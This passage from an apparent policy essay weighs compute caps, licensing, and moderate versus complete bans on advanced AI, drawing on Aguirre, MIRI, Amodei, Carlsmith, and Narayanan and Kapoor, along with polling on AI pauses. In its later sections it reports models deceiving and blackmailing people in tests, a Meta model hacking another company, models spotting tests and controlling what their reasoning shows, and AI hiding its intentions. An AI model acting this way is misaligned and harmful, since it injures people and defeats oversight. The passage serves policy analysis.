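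His point is a good reason to recruit regulators from outside the industry. Without independent staff, an agency may end up serving the companies it regulates. Critics call this regulatory capture, and they have made the same charge against proposals by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A compute cap is less vulnerable to capture than a license, because an inspector who counts FLOP has less discretion than a board that decides whether a model is safe.

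### Superintelligence for everyone

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, joined the dispute with a manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. Meta would therefore give billions of people a free AI agent and auction extra compute to those who want to pay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that centralization worried him more than the specific risks other people discuss. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

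Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on open-weight models and wants fewer limits on training data. He would have companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it could protect critical systems without delaying a release. He warns that even a month's delay could help foreign competitors. But he supports American export controls on chips, which limit other countries' access to computing power.

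The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and paid compute makes that unlikely. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes reaching the limit of a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription and being offered five times as much use for $100. He argues that if AI becomes as necessary as a smartphone and compute stays scarce, rich people will be able to buy far more help than poor people. An auction gives compute to those who can pay the most, even if others need it more.

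Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that Zuckerberg ignores the power of whoever owns the computers. She calls control of compute a tool of domination as powerful as a model's secret parameters. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Meta is trying to catch up. Zuckerberg acknowledges that compute will always be finite, but he would let these companies decide how to divide it.

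One of Zuckerberg's own examples strengthens her objection. He imagines a self-improving AI that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. If only one company had such an AI and ran it on a share s of the world's compute, it would surpass everyone else combined when

100 × s > 1 − s,

or when s exceeded about 1 percent. Free agents for the public would not prevent this. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach this stage at about the same time and devote most of their compute to people's goals, so his balance of power depends on a handful of companies.

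### Rules that favor newcomers or incumbents

A cap on training runs costs developers below it nothing, but a license can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If testing, legal work and delay cost $20 million per application, they would take up 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on a company's size can cover a huge firm that works mainly in another industry and is only experimenting with AI.

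The higher a cap is, the fewer organizations can afford to reach it. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Thousands of companies and universities could pay that. A run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, before salaries and experiments, so only very rich companies and governments could reach it.

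But a lower cap requires more surveillance. Howard argued that compute limits were unenforceable because video gamers could pool the chips in their home computers. If a million gamers each contributed 10^13 FLOP per second, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day but would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Slow home connections would make both much harder. Still, a government that set a very low cap might eventually want to monitor personal computers, which would give it much more power over ordinary people.

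Limits on the total supply of compute are the most likely to protect incumbents. A permanent halt to new data centers would make the existing ones more valuable, just as a fixed number of taxi licenses enriches existing holders. It could also raise the price of AI for O'Malley's poorer users. A cap on the share of compute used for research would leave more compute for customers, but a company with ten times as many chips as a competitor could still do ten times as much research.

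Exempting governments from a cap would undermine the argument that it spreads power. If armies could train models above the limit, the state would have the strongest models and no private competitor, and its contractors would keep the expertise. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. MIRI's draft treaty covers armed forces, which would make it harder to get countries to sign but fairer to those who don't control an army.

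Expensive data licenses also favor large companies, especially those with their own supply of users' posts and videos. A license fee set as a percentage of revenue would be easier for a newcomer to pay than a lump sum.

Restrictions on open-weight models would remove an important source of competition. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter's customers can easily compare prices, so the figure probably overstates these models' share of the whole market. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American companies have switched to them.

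Free models do not necessarily displace the largest companies, though. The same paper compares them with open-source software, which established companies learned to profit from because they controlled the infrastructure or the customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models two opposing effects of openness. Openness makes a model cheaper to adapt, so customers gain experience with it and tend to stay, but it also releases knowledge that helps a competitor. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argues in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that releasing a model's parameters achieves little while large technology companies own the computing power.

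Public compute would address that problem more directly, but governments have offered little of it. In 2023 the AI Now Institute noted that Britain planned to spend £100 million on compute while Amazon was investing $35 billion in data centers in Virginia alone. It also warned that the original plan for an American public research resource would have amounted to one or more contracts with the big cloud companies. Goodman would require these companies to serve customers on equal terms and publish how they allocate capacity. She also suggests making them set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, schools and local governments, as cable companies had to reserve channels for the public.

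A cap would make public compute more useful. Without one, a fixed public budget buys a smaller fraction of a frontier training run each year. With a cap at 10^25 FLOP, the largest legal run would cost about $14 million at the same rental price, so a public laboratory with Britain's budget could afford several.

### Aguirre's caps and the 2023 license

Aguirre's caps would modestly spread power among rich organizations. The leaders would have to stop at 10^27 FLOP while their competitors caught up, and developers could still release smaller models openly. His second cap, on speed, would prevent a company with a million H100s from running one system on all of them. But the caps would not change who owns the data centers. That company could still run ten systems of the maximum size, while a competitor with 100,000 chips could run only one.

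Other parts of his plan could concentrate power. Strict liability would be harder on small companies, which are less able to survive a lawsuit than large ones, and on developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what users do with them. The regulator that can switch off large clusters might also favor some owners over others. Courts would need the power to overturn its decisions quickly, and the caps would have to apply to the government too.

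The licensing scheme that Howard criticized would concentrate power much more. A newcomer would have to pay for approval before catching up with the leaders, while a company that already had a license could keep growing without limit. Open-weight models might never qualify, because anyone can retrain them after release. Lawmakers could reduce these effects with published standards, free testing and deadlines for decisions, but they would also need a cap to stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. One advantage of licensing over a cap is that a regulator can reject a dangerous general-purpose model however little compute it took to train. People who consider such models a serious threat may accept some concentration of power to stop them.

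## Why choose a moderate limit over a complete ban?

A stricter limit on AI takes more power to enforce. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that whoever ran a worldwide system of control over computing power "would necessarily possess great power". A moderate limit would need less enforcement, but it would permit more of the AI that its supporters fear.

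No well-known writer seems to have argued for a moderate Butlerian Jihad by name. Hoel used the name in The Intrinsic Perspective for an all-or-nothing rule, and Poulos rejected the idea entirely in Blaze Media. The case for moderation has to draw on people who disagree about much else, including a physicist who wants caps on computing power and two legal scholars who would impose no limit yet.

### Level, scope and duration

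A limit can be moderate because it is high, because it covers little, or because it ends soon. Aguirre's cap on training compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A law against systems that are all three of autonomous, general and highly capable is narrow because it would not cover a drug-design program. A one-year halt is moderate in duration even if it stops every training run in the world.

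These choices are separate, and the main proposals combine them differently.

| Proposal | Level | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Low: 10^24 FLOP | Training of general AI and research into better methods | Possibly decades |
| Aguirre's caps | High: 10^27 FLOP | The largest training runs and the fastest systems | Until stronger AI is demonstrably safe |
| Larsen and Dean's share cap | 15 percent of a company's compute | Capabilities R&D | A stopgap of about a year |
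| Sanders bill | No new capacity | New and upgraded AI data centers | Until Congress passes the required laws |

None of these would take away today's chatbots. Even Scher and colleagues, whose cap is the lowest, want to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications". *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* reports widespread agreement that a moratorium would not withdraw current systems. In practice, a "complete ban" means a ban on developing AI much further, and its supporters disagree with moderates about how much further is safe and who should decide.

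### Benefits without the most powerful AI

Aguirre makes the main argument for a narrow limit in "Engineering the future," a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. His premises are that AI tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, and that a limit on the most dangerous systems would leave those tools legal. If both are true, people would lose little by accepting the limit.

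Aguirre uses "tool" to mean a system that lacks autonomy, generality or great capability, or that people can reliably control. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and very capable but passive. Engineers could combine such tools into larger systems, as long as people could follow what each part did and made the important decisions themselves. He thinks medicine would advance quickly if biologists had better tools, even without a data center full of artificial biologists.

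Mathematics is a harder case for this view. A difficult proof may need ideas from several distant fields, and a general model is more likely than a narrow tool to connect them. Aguirre would permit such a model if it stayed passive or under reliable human control, but a rule that allowed only narrow tools might delay some discoveries by many years.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would also take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can wait for the benefits, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. That is true of humanity but not of everyone now alive. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that faster AI would have saved every one of them, which is far too generous. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worth accepting if it reduced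 the chance of human extinction by more than

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 7 points. If faster AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, the figures fall to 0.07 and 0.7. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, while counting the other disasters AI might prevent weakens it. Nobody knows the true numbers, but the calculation shows why duration matters. Someone who thinks a limit would reduce the risk by two points has a reason to support a short halt, but may have none to support one lasting several decades.

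The benefits argument is much less useful for deciding where to set a compute cap. MIRI's draft could also exempt medical technology and self-driving cars, so its low cap would preserve many of the same tools. A high cap may also fail to keep out dangerous systems. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that combines autonomy, generality and great capability. He doubts that a cap would prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap was quite low, so he adds liability and safety standards. He says only that people may be able to manage the tools that remain.

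### Enforcement and agreement

Moderates also argue that a limit on a few large companies is easier to enforce than one on everybody, and that more people will accept it. Aguirre expects his caps to affect only large clusters and a handful of companies. Inspectors could rely on readings from the chips without seeing data or models. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would apply to anyone with more than 16 advanced chips.

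The difference would shrink over time. As chips improve, smaller clusters can reach the same speed, and better algorithms may force governments to lower the cap. A rule that now affects five companies could affect hundreds of organizations a few years later. Its supporters would then need the inspectors they had hoped to avoid, and would have to persuade people who never agreed to inspections to accept them.

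Agreement between rival countries is a separate problem. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) disputes the common assumption that each country would cheat on any limit because the winner of the race gains so much. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, and 60 percent if a rival does. If both go slowly, the risk might be 10 percent, and the resulting world order would be somewhere between the ones the two countries want.

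His example becomes clearer with values attached. Count extinction as 0, a world led by your own country as 1, and a world led by the rival as v. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 to you. Going slowly is worth

0.9 × (1 + v)/2,

which is greater than 0.5 whenever v is above about 0.11. Your government would therefore keep the agreement unless it considered a world led by the rival less than a ninth as good as one it led itself. If the rival rushes, however, your best choice is to rush as well. Each side cooperates only if it expects the other to, so verification matters a great deal.

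The same arithmetic shows the problem with a weak agreement. Suppose a moderate limit reduced the risk only to 40 percent. Going slowly would then be worth 0.6 × (1 + v)/2, so a government would comply only if v was above about 0.67, and few governments think that highly of their rivals. Each country gives up less under a moderate limit, but it also has less reason to comply if the limit removes little of the danger.

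Supporters of a complete ban rely on countries' shared interest in survival. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that any state that understood the threat would want to join. They note that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them.

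But all of this assumes that governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in it will rush whatever others do, and won't want an agreement. A moderate limit's main advantage in building a coalition is that it could still appeal to such a government for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or preventing cyberattacks.

### Amodei's warning about backlash

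In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that governments should begin with limited rules and look for evidence that would justify stronger ones. He thinks those that adopt heavy rules before they have strong evidence will often regulate the wrong thing, and that people who doubt the danger will resist. He also says the attitude that no action is too extreme "simply leads to backlash".

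His evidence is partly political. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people who worried about AI became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without evidence to support them. By 2025, policymakers cared mostly about AI's opportunities. He also cites Anthropic's own safety policy, under which the company repeatedly drew lines that seemed important beforehand but silly later.

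Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who oppose limits on building AI, support part of this account. They recall that California's 2024 safety bill was opposed both by companies protecting their profits and by scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority, and that it united them.

Still, the evidence that extreme proposals caused the change is thin. Amodei himself gives another cause, the trillions of dollars a year that AI can earn. He says policymakers have largely rejected even the chip export controls and modest regulation that Anthropic supports. If moderate proposals also fail because of money, moderation offers less protection than he suggests. He also has an obvious interest in light rules, although he grants that much stronger action may eventually be necessary.

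In *Book Review* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that MIRI and "incrementalists" like himself each think their own message is better politics. The incrementalists think caution keeps them on good terms with companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful language and might respond to a clear demand. Neither side has much proof, and both would probably hold their positions anyway.

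Amodei also called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or slow it substantially. If democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He saw room for only a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny chips to their rivals and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, for a few years at most. However, the American lead over China is probably less than a year. By November Amodei was proposing that companies wait before using new models for AI research, a more direct limit than any in his January essay.

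### Preparing to regulate

The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock would postpone limits too, but they want governments to spend the time preparing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what abilities such AI would have, or what its benefits and dangers would be.
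- Governments will have to oversee any technology with that much military importance.
- Building the capacity to oversee it will take years.

They conclude that governments should quickly acquire expertise, information and flexible legal powers without slowing AI now. They call this strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on it. They say the stakes justify even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless.

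Their main reason for not regulating yet is that governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made obsolete. They also fear that rules are hard to remove once an industry has adapted to them. They object to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form bans any risky activity until someone proves it safe, arguing that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

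Helping governments understand AI better is hard to object to, but Winter and Bullock concede that such preparation may stop being enough if powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Their first and fourth assumptions are then in tension. An agency that needs five years to become competent will be ready if powerful AI arrives in ten years, but not if it arrives in two. In that case, lawmakers will have given up the chance to slow AI while they built the agency.

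Besides a law allowing a compute cap, governments would need a register of chips, trained inspectors and tested ways to verify what the chips were doing. Carlsmith calls such preparation "building the brakes" and considers the case for it strong even for people who don't yet want to use the brakes. But chip owners would have to report what they owned, and some of the loss of privacy that a cap involves would begin before the cap took effect.

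Winter and Bullock also wrote that a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centers had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. This forecast, published on 20 April 2026, was one of their reasons for asking supporters of stricter limits to back their plan first. Less than three months later, New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to large new data centers. A state order is far from a national law, but their forecast was too confident.

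### The case for a complete ban

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, make the best-known case for a complete ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book:

- A superintelligent AI would be able to destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
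- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

If all three are true, no country or company can safely build one, and governments should stop everyone from trying. According to a review in Lawfare, the central thesis is unproven. Amodei disputes the second premise. He says models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text, so nobody can deduce from first principles that they will seek power. But he accepts that some of their strange behavior could be persistent and destructive, and he considers that enough to pose a real danger.

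A ban can still be justified on that weaker premise. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent, while MIRI's estimate seems to be above 95. On the earlier calculation, a ban that removed a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worth about 14 years of delay, even if faster AI would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. It is harder to justify making the ban complete.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows which level of computing power is safe. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest a limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person. They admit that this would burden people somewhat, but think few would notice, because nine chips cost at least $270,000. They argue that a limit set too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while with one set too high, "everyone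 dies." They therefore see no point in searching for the exact level at which a data center becomes dangerous.

If there is one chance in a thousand that the dangerous level lies between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, permitting that range would cause about 8 million expected deaths, more than almost any benefit from slightly larger models could justify. But one could make the same argument about any range, including the one below 10^24, where MIRI's proposal still permits some training. The proposal also leaves existing models running. The argument supports a cautious limit, but it doesn't determine how low that limit should be.

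In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky argues that people can't find the dangerous level of AI by trial and error, as engineers usually do. A superintelligent AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, he says, so people would have no second attempt. He compares further progress to dancing across a minefield and wants a line drawn "sharply and conservatively".

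Yudkowsky also denies that a partial limit brings a partial benefit. Closing one coal plant slightly reduces global warming, but he argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5 percent of humanity. Likewise, a ban in one country would fail if data centers in Iceland could continue. He recalls telling supporters of a national halt to data centers that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from abroad. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. His description of their proposal fits the Sanders bill.

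Carlsmith disagrees about partial limits because he thinks researchers could use an extra year to learn how to control the next generation of AI, especially if AI systems did much of that research. He thinks a halt to all AI development would also hinder the safety research it is meant to allow time for. So the two disagree mainly about whether safety research can succeed within a few years. A one-year limit might be decisive if it can, but would change very little if the research needs decades.

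Many supporters of a complete ban also distrust moderate limits because they expect any permitted level to drift upward under commercial pressure. The American government, for example, has agreed to let China buy a more powerful chip than some that its export controls first restricted. But some limits have lasted. Britain has kept its 14-day limit on research embryos since 1990, although its regulator has proposed doubling it. However, companies had far less to gain from studying embryos for longer than they have from building larger AI models.

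Hoel's axiom is meant to resist this pressure by having people regard a machine as an abomination, which leaves no number to negotiate. The Erewhonians, by contrast, argued for years over 271. But a company that could not ask for a higher limit would argue over definitions instead, saying that its new model was specialized or wasn't really a mind.

A complete ban could also grow out of a moderate one. Some supporters of a complete ban would start with a treaty that banned less, stated openly that its purpose was to prevent superintelligence, and let members extend the ban as they learned what else it should cover. The precedent is nuclear weapons, which were restricted in stages. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, separate treaties set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, limited the spread of nuclear weapons in 1970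 and reduced American and Soviet arsenals in 1991.

That took 35 years, and there may be less time to limit AI. Companies that had invested in whatever remained legal would also oppose each extension. Even so, inspectors and a chip register would be useful under any later treaty, so a supporter of a complete ban has good reason to accept a moderate limit first, unless it would use up the political will for anything stronger.

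### The case against any limit

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both moderate and complete limits on building AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that new methods can appear suddenly, but most benefits and harms come later, when people build products and change how they work.

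Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, errors slow adoption further. One hospital system for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but later missed two-thirds of cases.

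Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments will have time to regulate uses of AI as they appear, and that people will stay in control. They also think restricting who may build AI would do harm. As training becomes cheaper, enforcement would require ever harsher surveillance. If only a few companies could build strong models, thousands of products would share the same flaws, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them. Finally, they argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

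Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would fund research on AI risks, protect whistleblowers, set up early warning systems and help defenders use AI. Most of these measures would be useful under any view of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favor openly available models. Such models help defenders and spread power, but they could also make a superintelligence impossible to contain. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two views is unlikely to work.

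This objection to moderation is serious, but it applies more to some limits than others. A ban on open models would increase control but reduce resilience. A high compute cap would still let developers publish any model below it, so defenders could keep their tools even though the largest training runs would stop.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three features of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. A compute cap passed by Congress would have the first two, and one imposed by emergency order would have all three.

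They support the argument with the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. Similarly, programs that find software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have mostly helped defenders.

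The comparison is weaker for AI models that need enormous training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but the most powerful models depend on chips that only a few factories can make. Their stronger point is that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a limit on a few American companies would soon be undermined. This would matter less under a worldwide cap, because the developers of open models would have to stop at the same level.

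They also concede that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for the slow process of adoption, and that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that they must remain gradual. Its author still opposes slowing down, arguing that the West must not weaken its defenses while its adversaries grow stronger.

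### The disputed facts

Much of this disagreement depends on how soon dangerous AI could arrive, and evidence from 2026 favors the people who expected it early. In January, Amodei cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported figures of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, AI would manage a month of human work, about 167 hours, by around September 2027. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had forecast that milestone for 2029.

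This strengthens Winter and Bullock's assumption that transformative AI could come within ten years, but it weakens their case for postponing limits while governments prepare. It does not directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about adoption. In their 2026 essay, they could still point to ordinary economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent. Their argument is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own tools immediately. Winter and Bullock report that AI already writes most of the code for new models at some leading companies. Models may therefore improve within months even if hospitals take decades to change.

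People also disagree about whether there will be a clear warning before AI becomes dangerous. Amodei's plan depends on one, because it would tighten the rules as the evidence gets stronger. Yudkowsky doesn't expect one in time. There have already been small warnings, so anyone who expected no sign of trouble before a catastrophe was wrong. Models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests, and in August a Meta model hacked another company.

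But a policy of waiting for evidence depends on warning signs that may become harder to read. Yudkowsky notes that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

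People can also ignore a warning they have seen. Alexander observes that most people respond to every predicted disaster by waiting to see whether the prediction becomes more convincing. Waiting would have spared millions of people from forced sterilization during the overpopulation panic, but it left countries unprepared for COVID-19. He thinks people should act earlier on AI than on most such threats because a superintelligence could outmaneuver anyone who tried to respond after it appeared.

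Whether to choose a moderate limit or a complete ban depends most on whether governments could tighten a limit in time. In an appendix to Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower his cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety. Since better methods can make a fixed cap less effective within a few years, the agency would have to lower it regularly, against the wishes of companies that had planned for the old level.

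The US government showed in 2026 that it can act fast. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare. The models were available again on 1 July. This weakens the claim that governments cannot stop a powerful model once it exists, but making one company withdraw its models for 19 days is much easier than lowering a worldwide cap and keeping it low.

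A complete ban also gets harder with delay. In the July 2026 version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues write that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist. A moderate cap with scheduled reductions could start with less political will, but its supporters would have to win agreement to the reductions at the outset, before companies built their plans around the higher limit.

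## How have voters and governments received such limits?

American voters have been more open to limits than the forecasts of Amodei or of Winter and Bullock suggest, though few treat AI as a main reason for their vote. Amodei expected extreme demands to provoke a backlash, and Winter and Bullock thought a moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Governments have been much more cautious than voters.

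### The pace of AI

In late September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast" (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points overall but would be wider for Republicans alone, so Republicans may be evenly divided.

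Other polls found both higher and lower figures. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports only half, from a survey of 1,502 registered voters. A new group led by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, commissioned that survey and had no obvious reason to want a low number. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues.

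Most Americans also want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Competition with China is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

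People can want AI to slow down without wanting a compute cap. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared a train of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. A cap on the largest training runs might not help him, since even MIRI's draft treaty could exempt self-driving vehicles. A law requiring a human driver, which would regulate how people use AI rather than computing power, would protect his job more directly.

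### Polls about particular limits

Voters still favor limits when pollsters describe a specific one. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such limits, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That condition sounds like the rule for a new drug, and respondents may not have realized that the proof could take decades.

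Polls that offer a choice of policies show more moderate views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June the AI Policy Institute, which studies advanced AI and runs polls on it, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures to make AI safe to deploy over either an outright ban or no rules.

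These results conflict less than they seem to. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a voter can want to forbid it and still want today's AI to improve. The question format matters too, because people often choose a middle option when offered one, but can only accept or reject a single bill. Together, the results are closer to the moderate version of a Butlerian proposal than to the absolute one.

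Voters also say they would accept some costs. Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to prioritize AI safety even if that slowed development, according to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose careful development and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of China. "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, though, and neither question covered what people would give up themselves.

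Data centers provide a better test, because voters can easily picture a building and some have one planned nearby. In August 2026 the Marquette University Law School Poll asked registered voters in Wisconsin about a one-year ban on building data centers. Sixty-seven percent were in favor, including 83 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). The share of voters who thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 78 percent, although the pollsters had changed the wording of the question.

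Nationally, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October 2026, up from 28 percent in January, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). But opposition to a nearby data center is a poor guide to opinion on AI policy. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters did not want a data center near them but did not want Congress to get involved either. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for state moratoria also weakens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage.

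Voters also care less about the issue than the large majorities suggest. Only 5 percent of the Wisconsin voters named data centers as their top concern, while 43 percent named inflation and the economy. A politician who ignores the majority on data centers may therefore lose very few votes.

A cap would need an enforcer, and voters don't agree on one. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 31 percent approved of Trump's performance on it. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, only 8 percent of Democrats, 9 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, according to ScheerPost (2025). When the Future of Life Institute asked adults who should decide how advanced AI develops, they ranked international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientists ahead of the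 companies. MIRI's proposed international agency fits that ranking better than a system run by one president would.

### Sanders, Bannon and the superintelligence bill

The campaign for limits grew quickly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). Days later, the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide.

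On 15 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute. Both men warned of catastrophe and attacked the power of AI billionaires, and Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risk.

Sanders and Bannon asked for different things. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving it no chips and no access to American technology, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders also wanted Congress to pass a law. Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred executive action by Trump, as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in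 *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*.

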